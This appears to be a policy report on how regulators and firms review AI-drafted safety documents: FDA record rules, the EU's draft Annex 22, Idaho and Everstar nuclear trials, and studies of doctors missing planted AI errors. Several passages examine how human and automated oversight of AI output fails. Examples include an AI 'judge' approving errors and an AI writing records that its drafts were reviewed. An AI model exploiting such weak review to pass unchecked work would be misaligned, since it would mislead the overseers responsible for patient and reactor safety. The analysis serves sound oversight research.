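FDA has extended the rules before, which is an argument for doing so again. Before Able, Section 211.194 also did not mention audit trails, and FDA interpreted it to cover them once it was clear that paper alone could mislead a reviewer. However, that section is about laboratory tests, and a draft limit is not a test result. Keeping every output would also be a burden, and the proposal in BioPharm International after the Purolea letter did not include keeping every prompt. A reasonable compromise might be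 to keep the sources and every output that proposed a different limit or set of tests, since those are the differences that could affect a patient.

### A truthful record of a shallow review

Suppose the second chemist in this example spends four minutes on the draft, sees that it is in the usual format and signs. The signature is attributable, legible and contemporaneous. The document is the original, the audit trail is complete, and the record is accurate in that the second chemist did look at the draft at the stated time. The record meets almost all of the data integrity rules even though the 75% figure may still be too low.

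These rules developed largely in response to people who hid results or lied about who did what and when. Such deception tends to conflict with another record, such as a security log or a stored test result, so an investigator has a reasonable chance of finding it. A shallow review creates no such conflict, so investigators can't detect it this way.

Section 211.194 comes closest to setting a standard for the review, since it requires a check of accuracy and completeness, but the only evidence it requires is the reviewer's initials or signature. The procedure that PI 041 recommends is more demanding, and a firm could use it to make reviewers write down what they compared. Specifications must also be scientifically sound, so FDA has grounds to object to a bad limit even when the paperwork is good. But someone has to notice the bad limit first, and a plausible but wrong number in an otherwise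 competent document is much harder to spot than Purolea's missing validation.

Saving the AI history would help with part of this problem, because a second chemist who saw the 85% limit would have reason to ask why it was rejected. But it would also give reviewers more to read. McDowall observes that many quality assurance staff have little expertise in electronic records and are content to review signed paper. Given a folder of prompts, outputs and source files, they might well check only that it was complete, without asking whether 75% is enough.

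## The European draft rules on AI in drug manufacturing

Firms must work out for themselves how the US record rules apply to an AI draft, whereas European regulators have tried to address AI directly. On 7 July 2025 the inspectorates' group PIC/S announced a consultation on three texts (*Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation*, 2025). They were a new Annex 22 on artificial intelligence and revisions of Annex 11, on computerised systems, and Chapter 4, on documentation. Inspectors from across the EU, working through the European Medicines Agency (EMA), wrote all three with PIC/S.

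The draft texts would become part of the EU's GMP guide, which also binds factories outside the EU that export to it. Chapter 4 covers every document a manufacturer keeps, Annex 11 covers any computer system used to make medicines, and Annex 22 adds requirements for AI models on top of these. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* describes Annex 22 as providing for human review "when necessary", and much of the argument since has been about when review is necessary.

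### The exclusion of generative AI

PIC/S's *Annex 22* applies to AI models in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It covers only models that stop learning once in use and always give the same output for the same input. Language models usually fail the second condition, and the annex explicitly says they "should not be used in critical GMP applications".

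Firms could still use language models for non-critical work, but "personnel with adequate qualification and training" should always be responsible for ensuring that the outputs suit their intended use. This resembles FDA's later request for an expert reviewer. Under a similar rule in PIC/S's *Chapter 4*, a signer's role and qualifications must match what the signature means, so a person who signs for "review" would have to be capable of reviewing.

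### Whether drafting a specification is critical

The drafters did not explain what makes an impact direct. The engineering society ISPE (2025) objected in its comments on the draft, warning that companies might read the term too cautiously. The only examples in the scope clause are predicting and classifying data, and writing a specification is neither.

Drafting a specification can be critical even though a draft has no effect until somebody approves it, because the specification determines which batches reach patients. If the heart tablet in the earlier example needs a dissolution limit of 85% and the approved document gives 75%, the laboratory will follow the document and pass tablets that dissolve too slowly, and no later test is likely to reveal the mistake. *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), a position paper from the international drug industry body IFPMA,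 treats generative AI mainly as a tool for managing text, with trained people checking its work, but its examples are reports and summaries rather than specifications.

The structure of Annex 22 also counts against the argument. The annex covers only critical uses, yet two of its clauses deal with models whose output feeds a person's decision. The drafters must therefore have thought that a use can be critical even when a person makes the decision. Otherwise, a firm could escape the exclusion by having someone sign off on the model's output.

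So choosing the tests and limits in a specification is probably critical under the draft, which would then bar a language model from doing it. Reformatting an approved specification probably isn't critical. Asking a model to gather the sources a chemist will use to set a limit is harder to classify, since a source it leaves out could change the limit. An inspector might well disagree with any of these readings. Draft Chapter 4 makes the company accountable for documents "produced or processed" with AI, but doesn't list any that AI is barred from producing.

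### What the reviewer would have to do

Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 are the two in draft Annex 22 on human decisions. Both apply when a model gives input to a person's decision and the firm has reduced its testing of the model. Clause 3.3 requires the firm to include the person's responsibility in the description of what the model is for, and to monitor that person's training and "consistent performance" as it would for any other manual process. Clause 10.5 requires the firm to keep records of the process. This "may imply" reviewing or testing every output under a written procedure, depending on how critical the process is and how well the firm has tested the model.

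In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari interprets these clauses as letting a firm test the model less if it does more to show that the reviewer is reliable. He thinks showing reliability is harder, because most teams have much more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently.

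A firm could comply with these clauses without learning much about how well its reviewers catch errors, since a reviewer who approves everything would still be consistent. The clauses don't mention accuracy or catch rates, and they don't specify what the records should contain, so a list of names and dates might satisfy an undemanding inspector. The comparison with other manual processes is more promising, because manufacturers sometimes test those processes against known results.

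Checking outputs one at a time can also miss errors that show up only across many outputs, however good the reviewers are. Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the seriousness of manufacturing deviations, which are departures from approved procedures. The quality team approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. Comparing months of ratings showed that one site had never received a high rating, though some of its deviations should have been high-risk. The tool had been trained on data from a factory making sterile products and looked for words such as "sterile", but this site did packaging. This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but the same could easily happen with specifications. A model that sets every impurity limit slightly too loose might never produce a limit that looks wrong on its own.

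The other two drafts would make some of the missing history easier to recover. Under draft Chapter 4, a record made at the time of a decision should show what was decided, why, and what influenced it. For an AI-drafted limit, that would presumably include the model's output. PIC/S's *Annex 11* lists repeated activities among the things audit trail reviewers should look for. If a chemist generated two limits inside a system covered by the annex, a reviewer would have reason to ask about the first. The audit trail wouldn't help if the chemist used a separate chat window.

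### How a firm validates a model

Manufacturers have to validate their computer systems as well as their processes. For ordinary software, draft Annex 11 requires manufacturers to list what the system must do and test those requirements with written scripts before putting the system into use. This works well for a program that calculates a batch's yield, because a tester can enter known weights and check the answer. A model trained on data has no separate piece of code for each requirement, so draft Annex 22 relies on statistical tests instead.

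A firm might use a camera model to accept or reject filled vials. The firm first describes the model's intended use, including the type of vial and the common and rare defects. An expert in the process then sets the acceptance criteria, and the firm approves them before testing starts. The criteria can't allow the model to do worse than the process it replaces. If, to use invented figures, human inspectors reject 97% of cracked vials and the model rejects 190 of 200 cracked vials, or 95%, the model fails. The firm then has to investigate and justify the result instead of quietly changing the criterion to 95%.

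The firm must test the model on vials that nobody used to develop it. If the firm splits one collection of images into training and test sets, the developers must never have had access to the test set. The firm also records how many times it has used the test data. A team that keeps adjusting a model and retesting it on the same vials may eventually get a pass by luck, much as Able's analysts recalculated results until one was acceptable.

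Once the model is in use, the firm must assess any change to the model, the surrounding system or the process, and decide whether to retest. It also monitors the model's performance and its inputs. If a supplier starts using darker glass, for example, the earlier test may no longer show how well the model finds cracks.

The rule against a decrease in performance works only if someone has measured how well people do the task. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process they want to automate. This is at least as true of document review as of vial inspection, and probably more so, because a badly chosen limit is harder to recognise afterwards than a cracked vial.

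### The dispute over the exclusion

Drapeau doesn't defend the exclusion, but his article contains a good case for it. Several of the controls in draft Annex 22 don't work on a language model that a firm rents from a vendor:

- The firm can't show that its test documents are independent, because it doesn't know what was in the training data.
- If it asks the model to explain a limit, it gets more generated text, which may not reflect how the model arrived at the number.
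- The model's probability for the next word is not a measure of whether the sentence is true, so low confidence is an unreliable warning.
- The vendor may change the model without the firm noticing, and then the old test results describe a different system.

A firm in this position would have to rely mostly on its reviewers. If it hasn't measured their performance either, it has little evidence that the process is safe. It is therefore reasonable to exclude such models from critical work, even if some of them write better specifications than chemists do.

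Industry groups object mainly to the draft's split between critical and non-critical work. ISPE argues that this is too simple because risk is a matter of degree, and points to existing international guidance that sorts models into three levels of impact on product quality. It wants firms to be able to use generative AI in critical work if they have evaluated it rigorously. The European drug industry federation took a similar position before the draft came out. EFPIA (2024) proposed that safeguards depend on the context, how much the AI controls and how far people take part in the decision.

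Determinism is a poor guide to whether a specification is safe, because a deterministic model can give the same wrong limit every time. People's work varies, and nobody has proposed excluding them from critical work. Drug makers also validate processes that vary, such as Drapeau's example of a drug potency test that uses living cells. They manage the variation by setting acceptable limits and monitoring performance.

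IFPMA adds that regulators may hold AI to a higher standard than people because AI is less familiar. It proposes measuring human performance so that both face the same standard. But it concedes that automation bias may be more common with generative AI, because the output seems human. To counter this, it recommends training, qualification and clear responsibility. Those might help, but measuring human performance would be more useful, since it could show whether reviewers find errors.

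The industry has been less convincing about what should replace the exclusion. ISPE suggests judging generative models by their relevance, coherence and calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right). These criteria could miss an omitted test. A glycerin specification with no test for diethylene glycol could still be relevant and coherent, and the model could be well calibrated about every limit it included.

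ISPE also wants to remove the passage about reviewing every output. It suggests that automated monitoring could flag anomalies to experts, who would review only when necessary. This would save a lot of time, and reviewers with fewer documents might read them better. But the experts would then depend on a second automated system, with the same risk of omission errors that Skitka found in flight simulations.

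If European firms may not use language models for specifications, an employee who uses one anyway has a good reason to hide it, even from the second reviewer. Neither side says much about this additional drawback of a ban.

### The June 2026 workshop and the status of the texts

The consultation closed on 7 October 2025. Annex 22 attracted about 1,300 comments, according to the notes of a February meeting with industry (EMA, 2026). At that meeting, industry associations asked regulators to allow generative AI in critical uses under a robust risk-based framework, but the regulators took no position.

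By May the drafters were considering whether the text could focus less on a model's type and more on its impact on quality and safety. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' group, described this decision in an interview for *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026). He said the drafters also had to decide how firms could reduce the risks.

EMA held a workshop on this question on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Experts presented on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed their contributions in private on the second. The questions published in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* are mostly about guardrails, which are controls meant to prevent, detect or contain a model's errors. EMA asked what evidence would show that guardrails work, what human oversight firms would still need, and whether that oversight would be enough. It also asked whether, for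 some critical decisions, no combination of guardrails and oversight would be sufficient.

In EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), representatives of industry associations lead all six topics. Human oversight gets 35 minutes and a 20-minute discussion. EMA also invited academics and regulators and asked the topic leads to present disagreements, so the drafters didn't necessarily hear only industry's view. But firms that want to use generative AI had a large part in framing the evidence.

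EMA said it expected the workshop to produce a report. That report would matter more than the workshop itself. Drapeau infers from the two days spent on guardrails that regulators are open to reconsidering the technology, but acknowledges that EMA has not said so.

Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, when Pharmaceutical Online published Bhandari's article. In February, EMA had expected to publish the final document by the end of the year. According to Drapeau, the inspectors' work plan sets a more modest fourth-quarter target of giving the Commission a final text. Even if the inspectors meet it, publication could easily slip into 2027. The exclusion is still a proposal that its drafters are reconsidering, so a firm cannot treat either the July 2025 wording or a softer version as settled.

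### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a general law on AI, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people should be able to remain aware that they may rely too much on a system's output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

Draft Annex 22 doesn't use the term "automation bias", but it would be more demanding in one respect than a rule that only requires reviewers to be aware of it. A reviewer can be fully aware of the bias and still miss a test that is absent from the specification. Clause 3.3 at least requires the firm to monitor the reviewer's performance.

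Article 14 also probably doesn't cover the drafting of specifications. It applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or policing and the safety components of certain products. An AI system that drafts drug specifications is not obviously one of these. IFPMA notes that the Act is not specific to medicines and needs further interpretation before drug companies can apply it. Unless regulators interpret the Act broadly, a drug maker's duty to guard against automation bias in document review will have to come from the manufacturing rules.

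### Validating the reviewer and the AI together

If a firm can't adequately test a language model alone, it could test the model and the reviewer as one process. Draft Annex 11 gives some support for this because its definition of a computerised system includes work done by trained staff. Under the draft, replacing a manual operation with a computer must also not increase the overall risk of the process. For an AI-drafted specification, the fair comparison is therefore between an AI draft with a review and a chemist's draft with a review.

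Drapeau would qualify reviewers with a test like one that makers of sterile drugs already use. In that test, workers carry out all their usual tasks on the filling line, but with a substance that microbes can grow in instead of the drug. The room and the people pass or fail together. A reviewer's qualification would apply to one system, one version and one task, and a change to any of these would mean reassessing the reviewer. The reviewers' test would cover particular failures, such as missing an invented reference or an altered fact under normal time pressure.

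A protocol for specifications of purchased liquid ingredients, such as glycerin, might work as follows.

1. The firm defines the task. The AI system drafts the specification from a fixed set of sources, and a named chemist reviews it. New active substances are out of scope.
2. Experts who will not be tested choose a set of ingredients and write down the tests each one needs and the range of acceptable limits. They keep these answers from the reviewers and from whoever writes the prompts. Where possible they use unpublished company material, since the model may have learned from public specifications.
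3. Other chemists draft and review specifications for the same ingredients without AI, which gives the firm a baseline.
4. The firm sets its criteria before the trial. No approved specification may lack a test for a poisonous contaminant, and other serious errors must be no more common than in the baseline. The reviewers must also find a set share of the errors in the AI drafts without "correcting" too many sound limits.
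5. The reviewers work through the AI drafts with their usual tools and deadlines. The firm scores each draft both before and after review.
6. A new model version, prompt, source or reviewer leads to a decision about retesting. Every few months, someone compares the approved specifications side by side to look for patterns like the one Bhandari found.

Scoring the drafts twice is important because a good model can produce accurate results even if the reviewer catches no errors. Suppose the AI system gets 95 of 100 specifications right and the reviewer approves all of them unchanged. If the baseline is 94, the combination passes, although the reviewer contributed nothing. If a later version of the model gets only 80 right and the reviewer still approves everything, the firm will approve 20 bad specifications. The separate criterion for reviewers is meant to prevent this, but five bad drafts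 are too few to measure with much confidence how often a reviewer catches errors, so the firm would have to plant some.

Reviewers who know they are in a trial may also read more carefully than usual. Mixing the test drafts into routine work would reduce this problem, but the firm would need a reliable way to remove them before anyone uses them to make or release a drug.

The second step would be the hardest for many firms. Purolea apparently had nobody who could have written the answers. A larger firm would have experts, but they might all believe, like the chemist in the glycerin example, that a supplier's certificate is enough. They would then leave the diethylene glycol test out of the answers too, and the reviewer and the AI system could both miss the test and still pass.

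## Nuclear safety documents drafted by AI in 2026

In US nuclear power, two government-backed trials in early 2026 tested AI tools on safety documents. In both, experts read the drafts and gave an opinion, but nobody published how many errors the experts missed.

In the US, the Department of Energy (DOE) authorises its own reactor test facilities, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial nuclear plants. Each requires a long document describing the plant, what could go wrong and what would stop it. DOE's version, called a documented safety analysis, serves much the same purpose as a safety case. If this analysis sets too high a limit for leaks from the reactor building, the building could pass its leak test and still release too much radioactive gas in an accident.

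### The Idaho trial

*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Idaho National Laboratory, describes how an AI tool from Microsoft wrote one chapter of a preliminary safety analysis. The chapter introduces the plant, the site and the argument that they are safe. The plant was a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor of generic design inside DOME, a real test facility that can host small reactors producing up to 20 megawatts of heat.

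1. The team turned an industry template into an outline and wrote a prompt for each section.
2. It uploaded design descriptions, engineering calculations and hazard evaluations.
3. For each section, the tool searched these files for relevant passages and gave them to a language model, GPT-4o, which wrote the text.
4. Nuclear safety analysts read the chapter and commented on it.

The team used GPT-4o, released in May 2024, because it was the newest model approved for the government's secure cloud. Newer models have long since surpassed it, so the trial is weak evidence of how often current models make errors, but it gives some idea of which errors reviewers notice.

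### What the experts noticed

The analysts found that the draft included features of other reactors. It described using boric acid to control the reactor and emergency core cooling systems to cool it, but the gas-cooled design relied on neither. It also gave a heat output of 600 megawatts, thirty times the maximum DOME can host. One analyst guessed that the model was generalising from larger gas-cooled reactors.

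Important numbers were missing from the draft. Some did not exist yet because the design was hypothetical, and others were in tables and images that the tool could not read. The draft also contained leftover prompts, first-person remarks and pieces of conversation between the AI agents that worked on it.

A nuclear safety analyst would probably spot 600 megawatts at once, and anyone could spot a leftover prompt, but other errors are harder to spot. In a separate comparison, the team had the same tool write the section on the plant's major structures. The draft limited leaks from the containment building to 10,500 cubic centimetres a second, but the limit in the design document is 5,500. The wrong number looks as plausible as the right one, so a reviewer has to look it up to catch the error. The analysts may not have missed this error, because it isn't clear whether the chapter they read contained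 it. But a count of such errors would have been more informative than comments on wordiness.

Newer models did better on that section. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both gave the correct leak limit, and the team's average scores were 2.5 out of 5 for the Microsoft tool, 3.3 for GPT-5.2 and 5 for Claude. But GPT-5.2 received full marks for factual correctness even though it left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong. The team took marks off for this under a different heading, so anyone who looked only at the factual score would have missed the omission.

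Even the draft with the perfect score may contain an inconsistency. To illustrate Claude's technical detail, the team quotes a passage in which the protection system acts when two out of four channels agree, but the passage lists only three channels. The team does not comment on the mismatch. The fourth channel may be elsewhere in the plant, or the "four" may be provisional, since it appears in curly brackets. A reviewer should still ask, because the number of channels affects how many can fail before the automatic shutdown stops working.

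The tool's settings also changed the draft's content. One setting controls how closely a passage must match the request before the tool will use it. At the loosest value, the draft included decontamination facilities and secondary control centres that had no clear basis in the project's documents, and at the strictest, it left out the figures for wind and snow loads. The settings are therefore worth keeping with the draft, like the rejected 85% limit in the earlier drug example.

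### Where the 50% saving comes from

The analysts estimated that the draft could cut the time needed to write the safety analysis by about half. Nobody timed the work or wrote the same chapter by hand for comparison. Sinha Roy and colleagues later call the saving "demonstrated", but it is an estimate by experts who had read one incomplete chapter. The estimate still has some value because they know how long such documents take to write.

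The estimate covers only writing time, though, and a faster draft can take longer to review. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chapter used to take ten days to write and four to review, and that AI cuts the writing to five. If the review then takes nine days because no author can explain where the numbers came from, the firm saves no time. If the review still takes four days, the firm saves five, but perhaps only because the reviewer didn't look into the numbers.

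In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) cited a recent study on AI's potential to cut writing time and regulatory review by as much as 50% while improving accuracy. Almost the same words appear in the abstract of Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues (2025), which is the plan for the case study and shares its main title. The plan contains no results, and the case study did not measure regulatory review.

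The planned test was much more demanding than the one the team reported. Analysts who had not helped write DOME's existing, DOE-approved safety analysis were to compare the AI draft with it and score the draft against a checklist. DOE staff were then to conduct a mock review. But the team used a new template that the approved analysis did not follow, so it had no document to compare the draft with section by section. The case study reports no checklist scores from the analysts and no mock review.

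This was a significant loss, because comparing the draft with an approved document could have produced a list of its errors, and the team could then have calculated what share of them each analyst had found. *AI For Permitting*, a set of slides from Idaho for an NRC workshop, includes measuring error rates among the steps for checking AI output. The same list of errors could be used to measure both the tool's accuracy and how well reviewers catch its mistakes.

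Idaho already plans to use the tool "to the maximum extent practicable" on a real project, the safety documents for another test facility called LOTUS.

### The Everstar trial

DOE announced the other trial on 26 March 2026. Gordian, an AI tool from the startup Everstar, converted the preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into the form of an NRC licence application. It produced 208 pages in about a day, which DOE says usually takes a team four to six weeks. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) identifies the document as chapter 5 of an application.

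Gordian's task was easier than drafting from design files. Experts had already written the safety analyses it used as sources, so people had thought about the content before Gordian rearranged it for a different regulator. Experts also wrote Gordian's instructions, which required citations and included routines for checking the output.

That seems a sensible use of AI, but DOE wants to eventually use the same approach to write preliminary safety analyses. One AI system could then convert a document that another had drafted, and the application's reviewer could no longer assume that an expert had worked out the original.

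DOE says the expert review checked the document for accuracy, missing information, consistency, grammar and structure, and was meant to ensure that the results were correct. A DOE spokesperson told Nuclear News that the expert had reached a more modest conclusion, finding the document "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document". Revision 0 is a first version that people expect to correct, so a draft could fit that description and still contain several serious errors.

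The published accounts of the trial don't give the number of errors the expert found or the time the review took. They don't describe a second team writing the chapter without AI. DOE estimates that the task typically takes four to six weeks, but it isn't clear whether that includes checking.

### A safety limit and an operating range

The DOE spokesperson also said that Gordian needed to get better at telling a plant's normal operating range from its safety limits, the values the plant must not exceed.

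As an invented example, suppose gas normally leaves a reactor at 700 to 750°C and the safety limit is 900°C. A fault that adds 100 degrees would take the gas from 750 to 850°C, still below the limit. But if the AI draft gives 900°C as the top of the operating range, the operator could run the plant at 880°C without breaking any rule in the document, and the same fault would take the gas to 980°C.

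A citation would not expose this mistake, because the number 900 is in the source document and the link would lead to the correct page. To catch the error, the reviewer has to read the surrounding text and understand what the number is for. DOE's announcement describes Gordian's output as "computed and verified, not inferred" and does not mention the problem.

### Drafts that mark their own gaps

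Another Idaho pilot dealt with omissions more directly. In *From Data to Evidence*, Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear used AI to draft a safety report for a research reactor at Idaho State University. The system covered 53 sections in about 90 minutes. Where it could not find evidence on a required topic, it put a marker in the text. The first draft had 201 of these markers.

These markers are probably the most useful feature in any of the nuclear trials, because they show a missing topic as a line on the page that somebody has to deal with. But the system can only mark topics on its list, and reviewers might come to treat a section without markers as complete.

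The first draft also contained four critical factual errors. One section described the fuel as highly enriched uranium, although the reactor uses low-enriched uranium. The system had retrieved general NRC guidance about other kinds of reactor, so the false statement could well have had a real citation. After adjusting the instructions and redrafting nine sections, the team reported no remaining unsupported claims, but a claim supported by a document about a different kind of reactor can still be false.

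Mandelli and colleagues offer an optional second AI model as an "independent judge" of doubtful sentences. Its findings go into a log that a company could submit to show that the draft had received independent review. The judge compares each sentence with the passages the system retrieved. If those passages are about another reactor, the judge may approve an error that the first model made by relying on them.

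### Who has to verify the document

Nuclear engineers already work under two duties. The NRC's quality assurance rules in 10 CFR 50 Appendix B, and the industry standard NQA-1, are generally understood to require that someone other than the original designer verify a design. 10 CFR 50.9, as it is usually described, requires a company to give the NRC information that is complete and accurate in all important respects. These duties would matter if a company submitted an application like the one Gordian drafted to the NRC, but the Idaho chapter was for DOE, which has its own approval process. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reports that the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing in July 2026, so a company should check the current wording.

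Design verification depends on knowing who the designer is. The designer is hard to identify when an AI tool proposes a temperature limit and an engineer accepts it. Under US drug rules, it is just as hard to identify who "prepared" a production record drafted by AI.

Moving a number from one document to another can change how the plant runs, as Gordian's trouble with limits and ranges shows. This makes it risky to say that drafting isn't design when it only involves copying and arranging, although a company could reasonably say so.

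The duty of accuracy applies regardless of who or what wrote the text. It gives the company a strong reason to check the text, and gives the NRC a basis for acting on an error once someone finds it. The NRC took a similar approach in a new rule in October 2026, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The rule lets companies use data and analyses from government demonstration reactors in commercial applications, which is close to the conversion that Everstar's tool performed. Applicants remain responsible for meeting every requirement, and must identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. Identifying these differences could be hard for the tools in the Idaho trials, which mixed up features of different reactors.

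DOE also hopes to use Gordian's approach for NQA-1 compliance documents in the longer term. If these include records of who checked what, an AI system could write the evidence that people reviewed its drafts.

### The argument over speed

The present licensing process is very slow. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) compares the roughly $500 million and seven years that the reactor developer NuScale needed around 2020 with a goal of $10 million and 18 months. The 18-month goal comes from Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to license reactors faster. According to the plan for the Idaho trial, the NRC spent more than 250,000 staff hours on NuScale's application and evaluated about two million pages.

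Nobody can read two million pages closely, so AI could improve safety as well as speed. Mandelli's system, for instance, detected that two chapters gave different figures for the reactor's power because one source used an outdated limit. People can easily miss a contradiction between chapters they read weeks apart.

Faster drafting might still do little to shorten the total licensing time. Dave looked at more than 1,200 licensing documents and found that exchanges of information, such as the NRC's questions and audits, dominate its dealings with applicants. If a faster draft leads to more questions, the whole process could take longer.

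The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues in *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* that language models are often inaccurate, invent facts and overgeneralise scientific conclusions, and that even minute errors can compromise nuclear safety thresholds. The 600-megawatt figure in the Idaho draft looks like a case of overgeneralising. But people make errors in safety documents too. A ban would make sense if AI drafts still contained more errors after review than human drafts, and neither trial compared the two.

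In AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), Guerra and Khlaaf also argue that the AI industry's demand for energy has put unprecedented pressure on nuclear regulators while governments reduce the regulators' independence. Better models would not remove this objection. If they are right, the NRC may become less able to catch what a company's own reviewer has missed. Faster drafting would then be riskier even if the drafts were no worse than before.

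DOE's plan for Gordian includes an AI "reviewing agent" to check whether documents are ready for submission. The Substack writer fissionstack, in *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?*, thinks this is probably fine but says there is no formal way to know. An NRC reviewer might ask which model version wrote a section, or whether someone had changed the tool's configuration since. The writer compares this with nuclear material, where operators who lose track of material must reconcile their records before continuing. Similar records for AI drafts would help an investigator reconstruct what happened.

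### Stein's five controls

Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a US think tank, wants to manage the risk rather than ban the tools. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, argues that the main question is whether anyone will catch the AI's errors when it makes them. The paper is about reviewers who use AI to assess safety evidence, but most of its five proposed controls would also suit people who review AI drafts:

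- **Independent verification.** For conclusions that matter to safety, a qualified reviewer forms an initial view before seeing the AI's.
- **Visible uncertainty.** The AI's output shows its assumptions and limits prominently.
- **Traceability.** Every finding links to the requirement, source or standard it depends on.
- **Manual practice.** Staff regularly do some reviews without AI to keep their skills.
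- **Accountability and monitoring.** A named person is responsible for each judgement, and the organisation tracks how reviewers behave, including in blind tests with planted errors.

The published accounts of the trials cover parts of this list. Gordian cited sources and identified missing information, and the Idaho tool named some of its source documents in the text. Neither account describes a blind test or an expert who formed a view before reading the draft.

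Stein's evidence comes mostly from medicine and aviation, because few nuclear regulators have used AI in reviews for long. Nuclear reviewers have some advantages over pilots, since they have months instead of seconds and several people usually look at the same material. But Stein warns that a long process gives them time to get used to an AI system that is nearly always right. He also cites experiments in which teams did no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had not flagged. Having a third or fourth person sign off on an AI-drafted safety analysis may therefore help less than it seems to.

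Independent verification is probably the most effective control for a single document, and also the most expensive. Stein would limit it to cases where an undetected error would be serious enough to justify the cost. For the gas-cooled reactor above, an engineer could work out the safety limit separately and leave the site description to an ordinary review, but someone would still have to decide correctly which parts matter.

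Some of the behaviour Stein wants to monitor is ambiguous. If reviewers changed 20% of an AI system's findings last year and 5% this year, they may have become careless, or the system may have improved. Stein treats such a decline only as a possible warning. Blind tests separate the two explanations better, because the number of planted errors doesn't depend on how good the AI is.

### The NRC's position up to December 2026

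The NRC has been more specific about its own use of AI than about applicants' use. Its internal AI policy does not govern uses outside the agency (NRC, 2025). Its September 2025 strategic plan includes generative AI for reviewing applications to renew licences or raise a plant's power. In June 2026 an official, Basia Sall, said that AI was shortening review times (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). Sall had told FedScoop in March that adopting AI too quickly would set the agency back (*NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests*).

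The NRC has also looked at gaps in its rules. An earlier version of its AI page lists an October 2024 assessment of whether the regulations suit AI in nuclear applications and a September 2025 public workshop on the subject. Another workshop, in September 2026, covered the agency's own uses of AI and the regulatory and technical questions AI raises across the industry.

The NRC's current overview, *Super Intelligence* (2026), lists that workshop but no rule or guidance specifically on AI-drafted applications. (The title follows a September 2026 executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in agency communications.) The overview, last updated on 4 November, also doesn't mention the formal working group on AI-assisted licensing that DOE was seeking in April.

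An applicant that submits an AI draft today therefore has good reason to assume that the ordinary duties apply in full. It also should not rely on the NRC's review to make up for a weak internal review. If NRC staff check the application with an AI that has learned the same generalisations about gas-cooled reactors as the AI that drafted it, the checking AI could miss a wrong number in the draft.

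## Experiments in which professionals check AI drafts containing errors

Neither nuclear trial established what share of errors its reviewers caught. Medical researchers have come closer to doing so by giving doctors AI output with known errors and counting how many they miss. Their experiments also test factors that organisations rely on to make reviews effective, such as the reviewer's experience and a signed acceptance of responsibility.

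### Drafted replies to patients

The experiment most like document review is by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Some US doctors now use AI systems to draft replies to messages that patients send through an online portal. The doctor reads each draft, edits it if necessary and sends it. The researchers simulated this with 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington, according to *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, the PcMED Project's summary for clinicians. Each doctor got 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the doctors removed the errors before "sending" the replies.

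On average, the 20 doctors missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each one, and only one doctor fixed all four. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, doctors sent 35 to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

Together, these figures imply that in roughly a quarter of the reviews, the doctor edited a faulty draft but left the error in. An edit in an audit trail is usually good evidence that somebody read the document, but a reviewer who improves the tone of a paragraph can still overlook the wrong dose in it. An auditor would therefore need to check what the reviewer changed, not only whether they changed something.

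In a survey, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. These ratings were understandable, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted problem. But they suggest that asking reviewers for their opinion of a draft is a poor substitute for counting errors.

The study had 20 doctors and only four faulty drafts, so the two-thirds figure could easily have been quite different if the drafts had contained other errors. The doctors also knew that no patient would receive the replies, so they may have been less careful than usual.

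*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) is a study of system logs from real clinics in a large New York health system, where 75 health professionals used only 19.4% of the AI drafts. The low rate isn't necessarily a sign of careful checking, because the system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. A professional who ignores most drafts might also send the rest without reading them.

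Errors in real drafts are also less clear-cut than planted ones. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 real conversations between patients and doctors. The AI drafts were often too long, skipped follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. A busy doctor could easily send a polite, accurate reply without noticing that it should have asked about chest pain.

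### How much experience helps

Organisations often respond to a risky draft by giving it to a more senior reviewer. The best-known medical test of whether this helps is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews along with other research on doctors who use AI. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

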